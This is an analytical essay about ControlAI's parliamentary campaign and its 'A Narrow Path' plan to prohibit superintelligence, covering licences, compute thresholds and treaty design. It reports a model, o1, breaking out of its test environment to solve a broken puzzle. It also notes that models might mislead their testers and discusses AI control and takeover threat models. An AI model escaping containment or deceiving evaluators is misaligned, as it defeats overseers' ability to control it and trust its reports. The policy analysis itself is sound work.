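# ControlAI's campaign in the UK Parliament and its plan to prevent superintelligence

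## What is ControlAI, and where did it come from?

ControlAI is a non-profit campaigning organisation that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Andrea Miotti started it in October 2023 while working at the London AI company Conjecture. Since late 2024 it has focused mainly on the UK Parliament. Its staff brief politicians in person on the danger they see in superintelligence, then ask them to put their names to a short statement calling for binding regulation, meaning laws that penalise AI developers who break them. Until now, AI companies have mostly made voluntary commitments. Well over a hundred lawmakers in Westminster and the devolved legislatures have signed the statement.

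Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The term has no settled technical definition, and ControlAI has used more than one. *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of ControlAI's website, defines it by power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Elsewhere, ControlAI has written of systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, which is a definition based on ability. A campaign can use both definitions, but a law needs one precise enough for a court to know what is forbidden.

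Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and ControlAI thinks it could arrive before 2030. It argues that nobody knows how to contain or control a system that is more capable than its makers. If such a system pursued aims that conflicted with human survival, people would have no reliable way to stop it from causing extinction, whichever country it came from. ControlAI therefore concludes that nobody anywhere should build one.

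ControlAI's argument depends mostly on its claim about control, and the scientists it has quoted in support give different reasons for that claim. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, holds that developers could not comply with any effective regulation today because they do not understand what they are building. Engineers train these systems on huge amounts of data rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thinks the problem is more basic, because people cannot verify a system that rewrites its own code or predict one more intelligent than they are. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, criticises the companies' conduct, saying they are not on track to solve the safety problems even though their leaders know the stakes. If Yampolskiy is right, superintelligence may never be safe to build,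 while Russell and Adler leave open the possibility that it could be once someone has done the necessary work. Other prominent researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, reject the extinction argument altogether.

The campaign relies most heavily on a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is close to ideal evidence for a campaigner, because some of the signatories had a commercial reason to play down the risk. But the campaign sometimes overstates what they signed. The statement gives no probability or date and proposes no law. In its headline, ControlAI claims that top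 experts consider the extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", which goes further than the statement's call for comparable priority. The company heads who signed did not endorse a ban, and they continued to develop AI.

### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective they had helped to set up in 2020 to build large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and give them away. Two of its models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, were the largest open-source releases of their time. EleutherAI's members also argued early on about the dangers of what they were making, and Conjecture's *Our Story* describes the company as an attempt to solve the control problem that came up in those discussions.

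Conjecture did this as a business. The EA Forum's *Conjecture* (2022), a short entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists investors including Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed later that year. In *Conjecture*, an anniversary post, Leahy (2024) writes that the company grew from seven people to 20 in two years and acknowledges that little of its early research had worked.

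Conjecture kept one approach, which it named Cognitive Emulation. Leahy distinguishes alignment, which means making an AI want what its users want, from control, the smaller problem of building a system whose abilities its makers know and which does exactly what they tell it to. He thought nobody had a solution to alignment, and Cognitive Emulation was aimed at control. Engineers would break a task into elementary steps of human-like reasoning, combine language models with ordinary software to perform each step reliably, and then assemble the steps into larger tasks. The result might write worse poetry than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but it would carry out ten simple instructions in order every time. By February 2024 Conjecture had its first enterprise customers for Cognitive Emulation.

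A company selling small, predictable systems stood to gain from limits on the largest ones, and its people then campaigned for such limits. This proves little about their motives, because their worry about control went back to EleutherAI, before they had a product to sell.

Meanwhile Leahy was becoming a public figure. In March 2023 he signed the open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He signed the extinction statement in May. By the autumn he was giving interviews ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit, which he attended, and warning that if people built systems more capable than themselves and failed to control them, "the future belongs to them, not us".

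### The first campaigns

That summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, prompted the creation of ControlAI. The organisation aimed to stop governments from endorsing responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set out the safety measures they will adopt as their models reach given levels of capability. Supporters saw these policies as a workable start. *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI's account of the campaign, describes them as a licence for companies to make their models ever more powerful without real limits.

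That October, Miotti and Wasil (2023) argued in *Taking control* that voluntary commitments were an inadequate answer to extinction risk. They proposed instead a multinational consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight, and a worldwide cap on compute, the computing capacity that goes into AI systems. Much of ControlAI's later programme already appears in the paper.

The campaign also made its case in public, with a hired truck that circled Parliament Square. The truck showed a video in which Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". The slogan on the back was that responsible scaling had no checks, limits or control. Some people in AI safety saw the truck as an attack on Christiano, while others thought it quoted him fairly. The complaint that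 the campaign was anonymous was better founded, because in mid-October its website did not name anyone behind it. The website later identified Miotti as director and disclosed that he also worked at Conjecture.

ControlAI says that in these few weeks it put AI on the front pages, reversed an endorsement of scaling policies, and kept them out of the summit's communiqué. It also says that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term when a questioner pressed him, and that he gave a speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk. The omission from the communiqué may well be real, but ControlAI offers no evidence with these claims that the government had been about to endorse the policies, or that a group only weeks old changed the government's mind. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary from the time, reports that all the biggest laboratories, including Meta, produced safety policies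 under pressure to do so for the summit, and calls this an excellent development. It also judges that the summit declaration neglected existential risk and that Sunak had used stronger language before. So the campaign may have kept the term out of the communiqué without stopping the companies from adopting the policies.

ControlAI's next campaign concerned the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators in Brussels were finishing. Germany, France and Italy had proposed exempting foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argues that the exemption would have left the most powerful systems unregulated and moved the whole legal burden onto small firms, which would have had to answer for faults in models they had not made. Negotiators agreed a text without the exemption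 in early December 2023, and the Act passed the following March. ControlAI says that it "defeated" the exemption, but other groups also opposed it. The Future of Life Institute, a larger and older organisation, attacked the same proposal in *Protect the EU AI Act*, for instance. Because several groups campaigned and many governments negotiated, nobody can credit the result to just one of them.

From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes, the realistic fake images, recordings and videos that AI can make of real people. Leahy connected the campaign to the group's worry about extinction, arguing publicly that to stop AI from killing us, governments should first regulate deepfakes. Deepfakes were already causing visible harm and a law against them was achievable, so they were a plausible first step towards regulating AI companies for larger risks.

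### Superintelligence alone

ControlAI published its blueprint, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. It says its UK work has focused since November 2024 on systematically briefing lawmakers about extinction risk from superintelligent AI. In March 2025 it named this method the Direct Institutional Plan. The plan is to draft specific policies, brief every relevant decision-maker directly, and ask each one for a public position.

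The belief was not new, as a ban on smarter-than-human AI was already on ControlAI's agenda a year before it narrowed its focus. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, it had commissioned a YouGov survey. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a newsletter from a fellow campaign, reported its results: 60% of the British public supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities. The poll is weak evidence of settled opinion, because a campaign group commissioned it and most people have never considered the question.

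In late 2024, ControlAI shifted to briefing legislators one by one. Its first campaigns had each tried to influence a decision that other people had scheduled, with only a few weeks to do so. The briefings have no such deadline. They are based on ControlAI's view that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. Meetings are a sensible remedy if that is the obstacle, but more of them will do less if lawmakers understand the argument and disagree, or agree and have no power to act.

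### Who runs it, and is it a spin-off?

ControlAI's *About Us* page describes the organisation as a private company limited by guarantee in the UK, a common legal form for British non-profits, and as a 501(c)(4) in the US, a tax category for non-profits that leaves them much freer to lobby than charities are. ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* gives the British company's registered name as Secure Future Research Ltd, which trades as "ControlAI". The American body has an address in Washington, and its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) names Miotti as the person who lobbies for it. The same entry records between €110,001 and €120,000 in gifts from February to December 2025, essentially all of it from "Secure Future Research", so the British company seems to have paid for the American body's first year.

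Miotti is the founder and chief executive of the whole organization. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had been advising. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* page lists him as US Executive Director. He leads its work in Washington, which ControlAI says began in mid-2025, before he took the job.

ControlAI's staff has been small throughout, though precise numbers over time are hard to establish. *Taking control* had two authors affiliated with ControlAI in October 2023. An undated ControlAI team list names nine people, including Mathias Bonde, a head of advocacy, and Leticia García Martínez, a senior adviser for UK policy. The list probably predates March 2026, since it omits Leahy. It also omits Samuel Buteau, who gave evidence to Canadian parliamentary committees for ControlAI in early 2026, which suggests that the organisation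 has grown since.

Judging by its people, ControlAI is largely a spin-off from Conjecture. Miotti had been Conjecture's head of strategy and governance, according to Wikipedia's *Draft:ControlAI*, which no reviewer had yet approved, and his 2023 paper lists him under both ControlAI and Conjecture. Leahy shared responsibility for the Bletchley campaign while he was running Conjecture. Adam Shimi, a policy researcher on ControlAI's list of nine, had run a programme for new alignment researchers at Conjecture in 2022. Those three, with Alfour and Chris Scammell, also wrote *The Compendium*, a long online statement of the case that advanced AI threatens human survival.

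The available evidence doesn't show whether Conjecture gave ControlAI money or office space. Conjecture had its headquarters in London, and ControlAI may well have used its desks, since the campaign's director was also on Conjecture's staff, but neither organisation mentions a shared office or a transfer of funds in its account of its own history. In his anniversary post of February 2024, Leahy takes credit for advising politicians and influencing global policy but doesn't mention ControlAI. ControlAI's legal form also counts against calling it a "spin-off" in the strict business sense. It is a company limited by guarantee, which has no shares, so Conjecture could not own a stake in it as a parent firm normally would. "Founded by people from Conjecture" is accurate, and "spin-off" works as shorthand for that if readers don't take it to mean that Conjecture or its investors paid for the campaign.

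### What a British lawmaker can do

The UK Parliament has two chambers. Voters elect the 650 members of the House of Commons, called MPs. Most members of the House of Lords, called peers, are appointed for life, and they can revise and delay bills but rarely stop them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also have elected legislatures, with powers over devolved matters such as health and education. Their members can sign a campaign's statement but cannot vote in Westminster. Ministers run the government, and nearly all of them sit in one of the two chambers. Most of the people ControlAI briefs are backbenchers, members who hold no government post and do not speak officially for an opposition party.

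Backbenchers can raise a subject in several ways, none of which obliges the government to act. A short debate ends with a minister's reply and changes no law. An amendment is a proposed change to a bill already before Parliament, sometimes a whole new clause. Members often propose one only to make a minister state a position, then withdraw it before a vote. A private member's bill is a bill from a parliamentarian who is not a minister, and ControlAI publicly invites parliamentarians to "table our bill" in this way. In the Commons, a ballot each session gives 20 MPs the best chance of debating time. Others can use the Ten Minute Rule, under which an MP speaks for up to ten minutes in favour of a proposed bill, one opponent may reply for up to ten minutes, and the House decides whether to let the MP introduce it. Many bills get that far, but very few become law, because the government controls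 most of the timetable, and on the Fridays set aside for private members' bills a single MP can stop an undebated bill from moving forward that day by calling out "object".

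## What does "A Narrow Path" ask countries to do first?

ControlAI had settled what it wanted from governments before it began briefing British lawmakers. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), published online on 7 October 2024, sets out a plan in three phases. Phase 0, called Safety, is a set of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The later phases are about holding countries to the ban and about the science that might eventually make powerful AI safe.

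*A Narrow Path* assumes that AI could cause extinction and asks what response would solve the problem. Besides making ControlAI's usual argument about control, its introduction says that nobody can predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before building it, and that the ways of measuring its competence afterwards are very limited.

*A Narrow Path* also estimates that superintelligence could arrive in 3 to 15 years. In a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview from the same month, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said the lower figure roughly followed a forecast by Sam Altman. The upper figure allowed for the possibility that building larger models would stop bringing improvements and progress would have to come from better algorithms. Some experts now expect superintelligence near the early end of that range. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist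 of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks full superintelligence is roughly two to three years away, according to Tom Reed's write-up of an interview with Irving.

Miotti doesn't believe the companies' present methods will be enough to control their systems. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people like and penalises it for answers they don't. He compares this to using candy and a stick to train an animal you don't understand, which teaches you little about what is going on inside it or what it will do in a new place. Even if one company found a way to control its systems, its competitors could still release dangerous ones.

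The introduction to *A Narrow Path* supports some of its claims poorly. A reader who checked the footnotes commented online that the paper cited a magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test for the claim that AI can already rival humanity, and cited nothing for the claim that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader thought both claims could well be true. These problems don't weaken the plan itself, which assumes the risk, but they matter more to a lawmaker whom ControlAI is asking to accept that assumption.

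### Why 20 years?

The 20-year figure is partly there to make the authors test their plan more strictly. If the goal were only to reduce the risk, almost any measure that helped a little would qualify. With a number, Miotti says, they could ask whether the whole set of measures would really hold for that long, which is more like checking a proof than having a general feeling about it. The figure is also a guess at how long governments need to build institutions, reach agreements and develop a science of intelligence. Miotti thinks they could do it in less time, but he expects delays, and he says that people who know how slowly institutions form tend to find 20 years too short.

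Neither reason explains why the ban should last 20 years rather than 15 or 30. The number also works poorly as an expiry date, because if nobody has learned to control superintelligence by 2044, the case for the ban will be as strong as it was in 2024. Miotti agreed when his interviewer suggested that the ban should last as long as the problem does, and that 20 years was mainly a figure for people to rally around.

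Others who fear superintelligence would accept a shorter delay. In July 2026 six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, proposed spreading its development over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The slower pace is meant to give society time to prepare. ControlAI's plan would forbid superintelligence for about twice as long, with no guarantee that it would ever be allowed.

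### What Phase 0 would forbid

Phase 0 forbids superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and AI whose capabilities nobody can bound in advance. David Wood (2024), in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, a post on his dw2 blog, lists the last three among the blueprint's headings, followed by licensing, monitoring and enforcement. All four prohibitions appear in ControlAI's short brief for policymakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which also gives figures for the licences. The wording differs between versions, and some of the differences would matter in a law.

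The brief and the blueprint set different thresholds for the ban on superintelligence. In the brief, AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". The blueprint's introduction defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses the collective capabilities of all humans, which is a far higher bar. A system somewhat better than a good office worker at most office work might break the brief's rule while falling well short of the blueprint's definition. Miotti says the threshold is vague because there is no way to measure intelligence. If scientists knew how much of it made a system uncontrollable, lawmakers could set the limit below that level, with a safety margin like those engineers use. They don't know, so the plan has to rely mostly on the other prohibitions and the licences.

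The rule against AI improving AI is meant to protect the other rules, because a regulator's limit on a system means little if the system can rewrite itself or build a successor that the limit doesn't cover. Miotti also fears an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve one another faster than people can follow.

"A Narrow Path" would prohibit "found systems" from improving other found systems, a category meant to keep the ban from covering much of the software industry. A model like ChatGPT is a found system because it comes out of a mathematical search, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the output is good. Its developers have in a sense found it rather than designed it. Handwritten code that optimises other handwritten code is exempt, and so are people improving AI themselves. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti said that a company could still use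 AI to transcribe a meeting about its next model, and Nvidia could use AI to design chips. He wants to prevent cases such as GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5. Companies would need internal protocols against this and would have to teach their staff that it is dangerous, and courts would settle borderline cases.

The rule on breakout follows the same logic, since confining an AI is useless if it can get out. In September 2024, weeks before the blueprint came out, OpenAI reported that its model o1 had done something similar on a small scale. Testers had given it a broken hacking puzzle that could not be solved as intended. The model gained access to the machine that hosted the puzzle, started a new environment there, and solved the puzzle in it. It got past one boundary but never left the server. People dispute whether this counts as a breakout, and Miotti wants outside inspectors,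 not the company, to decide such questions.

Under ControlAI's rule, the developer must show that its model can't escape. If testers find that it can, the developer must remove or constrain that ability, and if that is impossible, the model should not exist. The brief also lets the regulator forbid access to outside networks "even with authorisation" where it judges the extent of that access unsafe. So a company that gave its model unrestricted internet access could break the rule even if the model never escaped.

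European law requires companies to report a model's escape, whereas ControlAI wants to prohibit the ability to escape beforehand. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that guidelines under the Act treat a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which companies have to report. Companies already have good reason not to let their models escape, but Miotti argues that they also have good reason not to cause human extinction, and competition still pushes them to give models more power and more access.

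"Unbounded" AI is the least familiar of the four ideas. An engineer can calculate how many cars a bridge will carry before it is built, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes are still discovering new abilities a year later. Phase 0 would require developers to show in advance that a system lacks, or will not use, any capability the authorities consider dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Some systems would pass easily, such as a model trained only on cancer scans, which won't hack computers, or AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, which produces only protein structures.

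The developer would make its argument in a document called a safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence defines one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2025). *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how AI developers could write them, sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system is incapable of causing an unacceptable outcome, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, or that people should defer to other AI systems that judge it safe.

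Miotti's bridge comparison implies the first kind of argument, inability. But the brief calls only for robust arguments that the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern", which would also allow arguments about control and trustworthiness. The versions also differ on timing. Wood's list applies the rule to deployment, while the brief covers development too. A company would find it much harder to make its case before training a model than after training and testing it.

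### The regulator and its licences

ControlAI wants each country to turn its AI safety institute, the government body that tests advanced models, into an independent regulator. An AI Safety Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a model shut down. If a developer breached the prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. In extreme cases, the plan allows for dissolving a company and auctioning its assets.

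"A Narrow Path" proposes three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations) to train. Applicants would have to submit plans for reducing the risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down. Data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to keep track of their hardware and know who their customers are. Anyone building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be approved automatically unless the changes made the model significantly more capable.

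"A Narrow Path" uses compute because it is the best available substitute for a measure of intelligence. Researchers have found that models improve fairly steadily as developers use more operations to train them, a pattern called scaling laws. These laws are observations without an underlying theory, and developers can't use them to predict when a model will learn to persuade people or write good code. But governments can find compute, because data centres are large and expensive and use a lot of power, and very few companies make the chips. Miotti would also cap the total computing power of any one data centre. Anyone breaking the rules would then have to smuggle in more chips and run them for years, and inspectors could work out in advance how long that would take, as they do for a country trying to build a nuclear bomb.

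As a fail-safe in the licensing system, governments would test AI systems on the same tasks as human remote workers. A system that did better than the workers would be treated as having crossed the compute threshold, even if it had used less compute.

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay on the AI Snake Oil site (now called AI as Normal Technology), describes lobbying for AI licences as a form of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that keep out newcomers. That is a fair worry about a plan that only requires licences, but it applies less to Phase 0, which would forbid the largest companies from building the superintelligence they are racing to build.

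### One training run

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published the details. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (a number that training adjusts) per token (a fragment of text) in the training data. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by both numbers gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta reported.

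That is nearly four times ControlAI's threshold, so Meta would have needed a training licence before it started. It trained the model on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, or roughly 1.6 × 10^19 together. This is 160 times the threshold for a compute licence. About a hundred H100s are enough to reach that threshold, so it also covers a great many data centres that have nothing to do with superintelligence. A facility just below it, running at full capacity, would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the two thresholds fit together quite well.

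Under the prohibitions, Meta would have had to argue that a general-purpose model was bounded and show that it couldn't break out of its environment. It might also have had trouble with the rule on AI improving AI, because it had used Llama 2 to help pick out good training text for Llama 3. Each developer who built a product on Llama 3 would have needed an application licence. Meta would have had no practical way to make them apply, because it let anyone download the model.

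American rules at the time would not have restricted the same training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, required only reports. The reporting threshold for models was 10^26 FLOP, and Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the one for data centres was 10^20 operations per second. ControlAI's threshold for data centres is a thousand times lower.

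### Can anyone bound a system in advance?

"A Narrow Path" says in its introduction that nobody can predict how intelligent an AI will be before building it. Yet its rule on unbounded AI requires developers to say beforehand what their systems won't be able to do. Developers can do this for a cancer scanner, but for a general-purpose model the requirement seems close to contradicting the introduction.

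Miotti replies that bounding a general system is possible in principle but that nobody has done the work. One way would be interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, if it advanced far enough. Another would be to leave dangerous material out of the training data. A developer could then guarantee that its model had no knowledge of chemistry, provided, he adds, that the model hadn't inferred any from the rest of the data. But the developer would still have to predict what a very capable system can infer, which was the original problem. A model with a search engine could also look the chemistry up.

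On a strict reading, the rule would stop most new general-purpose models until the science improves. ControlAI may accept that, but it is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that other AI development would continue, and with his expectation that AI will automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence. On a looser reading, a developer would only have to argue that its model won't use a dangerous ability. General-purpose models could then pass, but the regulator would have to judge arguments about control and trustworthiness that experts do not yet know how to check.

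Sympathetic readers have noticed the difficulty too. Wood calls the Phase 0 list as good a starting point as any he has seen, but warns that dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly and that AI systems may mislead the people testing them. A competition entry from June 2025, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, called the definitions vague and the policies on capabilities technically unsound. It proposed a moratorium on all general AI until the tools for analysing it improve, and expressed doubt that even this would guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. The entry carries little authority because one person wrote it during a short research sprint, but the strict reading leads to roughly the same moratorium.

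### What happens when algorithms improve?

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is fixed, while developers are learning to train capable models with less compute. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of ControlAI's threshold. Weeks later DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. The same rule gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2, a strong model released by another Chinese company, Moonshot, in July 2025, so neither V3 nor K2 would have needed a training licence on compute alone.

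Developers can also shift compute from training to answering questions. Reasoning models such as o1 improve their answers by working on each question for longer, and a threshold on training compute doesn't cover that work. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that this was a challenge for a system based on compute, but denied that it invalidated such a system.

A developer could also stay under the licensing threshold for data centres by splitting up the training. Fenwick describes methods for training one model across many scattered, weakly connected sites. A hundred data centres, each just under ControlAI's threshold, could together perform Llama 3.1's training in about 44 days at full speed. In practice it would take far longer, because chips rarely run at full speed and slow connections waste much of their time, as Miotti points out. The run would still be illegal without a training licence, but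 the regulator would have a harder time finding it.

ControlAI answers that its scheme was never meant to rely on compute alone. The prohibitions also apply below the threshold, the board can move the threshold, and the remote-worker test should catch a model that is unexpectedly capable. LawAI also supports updating thresholds regularly. In comments on a Californian working group's draft report, it warned that thresholds based on training compute are particularly likely to become obsolete. But each time the board lowers the threshold, more companies and universities need licences. And the remote-worker test can only be run once a model exists, so it can't stop anyone from training a dangerous one.

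A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the company instead of the model, for example once its annual spending on AI research passes a certain amount. This would deal well with a large laboratory that finds a more efficient method, but would do nothing about a small group that finds one or copies it from a published paper. One commenter on the blueprint considered this its main weakness, because better algorithms are ideas, and watching large data centres does little to stop people from having them. This seems to me the most serious of the objections about compute for a ban that has to last 20 years.

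### Is AI already doing the research?

The ban on AI improving AI was contentious from the start. In the comments on the blueprint, one person called it too unpopular to implement or, if softened, too weak to be useful. A co-author replied that restricting the ban to found systems made it much less burdensome, since it wouldn't cover most software. Someone then pointed out that practically every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system.

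In October 2024 Miotti described a spectrum, and he thought the danger grew as people delegated more of the work to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic already said that their models were speeding up their engineers. Two years later AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Miotti's test was whether one model considerably helps to develop the next, and by that test the companies now routinely do what the rule was supposed to prevent. A government that adopted the rule today would be ordering them to give up their normal way of working, a much bigger sacrifice than in 2024.

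The ban could be read more narrowly. Wood's version of the heading covers AI that improves other AI "at machine speed", and the brief refers in one place to "autonomous self-improvement". Under this reading, a model could write code as long as people chose the experiments and reviewed the results. The ban would apply only when the process ran without them. Companies could accept this more easily, but an inspector would have to establish how much the people were really deciding, since an engineer who approves thousands of lines a day without reading them closely isn't really directing the work.

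Some scholars doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the result, much as people do, because a more capable successor might not share its aims. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume and that regulators should put more effort into other risks. His argument concerns what an AI would choose, but at present companies decide whether to use each model to build the next, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so.

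## How would the ban hold between countries, and what would follow it?

A ban in one country achieves little if companies can move their work abroad or a rival government carries on with its own. Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path*, Stability, is meant to prevent this with a treaty and international institutions. These would hold member countries to the ban and deal with governments or private groups that tried to build superintelligence anyway. Phase 2, Flourishing, is a research programme for powerful AI that people can control. *A Narrow Path* calls for countries to coordinate on all of this, arguing that it would be dangerous for one power to impose a ban on the rest.

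### A commission, a tribunal and a laboratory

The International AI Safety Commission would oversee the treaty. It would set limits on AI development for every member country and check that members kept to them, much as the national regulators of Phase 0 would do with companies. An International AI Tribunal would rule on disputes, such as one member accusing another of hiding a training run. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would be a joint laboratory where researchers from the member countries worked on making advanced AI safe. GUARD would have no legal competitors, though the commission would limit what it could build.

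Miotti had been working on these ideas since 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites his earlier plan for MAGIC, a joint laboratory that would have been the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. He also helped to draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision was a ban on AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. The blueprint combines the laboratory with the cap and adds a body to enforce them.

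For a government that gives up its own project, the main gain from joining is evidence that its rivals have given up theirs. Members would also share in GUARD's work, including access to AI models that had passed its safety checks. David Wood, on dw2, thinks a treaty should guarantee this kind of benefit sharing. He argues that "passive" AI, kept well short of superintelligence, could deliver the main economic and humanitarian benefits that governments hope for.

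Many governments may care more about the benefits of AI than about its safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports a ranking of priorities from the United Nations' 2026 talks on AI. Most other groups put safety first, but governments put capacity-building first, which means helping countries acquire AI skills and equipment. They were the only group to do so. It would be hard to persuade a country with no leading AI laboratory to join a treaty that mostly offered safety.

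GUARD's members would fund it, and the largest contributors would presumably expect the most say. One reader of the blueprint suggested that GUARD instead sell shares and subscriptions to its models, as companies do, which might make the industry more willing to accept it. But GUARD would then have a commercial reason to release models quickly, which is the pressure Phase 1 is supposed to remove.

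### From national law to a treaty

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) now wants the United States to start by prohibiting superintelligence at home and adopting a policy of preventing its development everywhere. It would then work with other countries on an international agreement. Each member would make sure that nobody built superintelligence on its territory, and members would act together against any outsider that tried, using export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

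This version gives one country a larger role than the 2024 blueprint did. If the United States adopted a policy of preventing superintelligence globally before any treaty existed, it would look to other governments a lot like the imposed ban that the blueprint warned against. The first country to pass a law would also bear the disadvantages alone while its rivals decided whether to follow. A government could protect itself by passing a law that took effect only once others had passed theirs, but under Phase 0 countries are supposed to act immediately.

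Scholefield and colleagues propose a less demanding treaty. AI development above a compute threshold could continue under audit, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause it if the risks became unacceptable. More governments could probably accept this, since they wouldn't have to agree beforehand that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. ControlAI would object that inspectors can't yet tell when a system is about to become uncontrollable, so the order to pause might come too late.

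The measures against outsiders would work best on countries that depend on members for chips and trade, and much less well on China or the United States. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, is more explicit about what happens when sanctions fail. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the agreement would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. If such a facility belonged to a nuclear power, attacking it could start a nuclear war.

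### Would the United States and China join?

The usual objection to such a treaty is that the leading powers are in a race, and each will refuse to join or will cheat. Wood, who favours a treaty, says that it must include both the United States and China, because leaving out either would restart what he calls a suicide race. He and Miotti answer the objection in similar terms, saying that no country gains from building something that would destroy it along with its rivals.

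A simple model shows when this reply holds. Suppose a government scores winning the race at +1, losing it at −1, a halt by both sides at 0 and extinction at −*C*. Building superintelligence carries a probability *p* of extinction, whoever builds it. If the rival halts, the government's expected score from racing on alone is (1 − *p*) − *pC*. That is higher than the 0 it would get from halting if *p* is less than 1/(1 + *C*). With *C* at 9, the government would cheat if it put the risk of extinction below 10% and keep the agreement if it put the risk higher.

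The calculation changes if the rival is already racing. A government that joins in, with an equal chance of winning, has an expected score of −*pC*. If it stays out, it faces the same risk of extinction and is certain to lose if everyone survives, so its expected score is −(1 − *p*) − *pC*, which is worse for any *p* below 1. Joining could still be the wrong choice if the extra haste made extinction much more likely. Otherwise, even a government that fully accepted ControlAI's argument would want to race unless it was confident that its rival had stopped.

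So the reply works only if both governments consider the risk high and each can check on the other, and neither is true yet. Miotti concedes that most policymakers don't take the danger seriously, that competition with China is tense and that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models, treating them as a national asset. The administration would have to change its approach a great deal before it put such models into a shared laboratory.

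Miotti writes that people were also pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have since tested their own. The world has survived this because countries can have nuclear weapons without using them. According to ControlAI, building one superintelligence could kill everyone, so a ban that failed as often as non-proliferation has would be a disaster.

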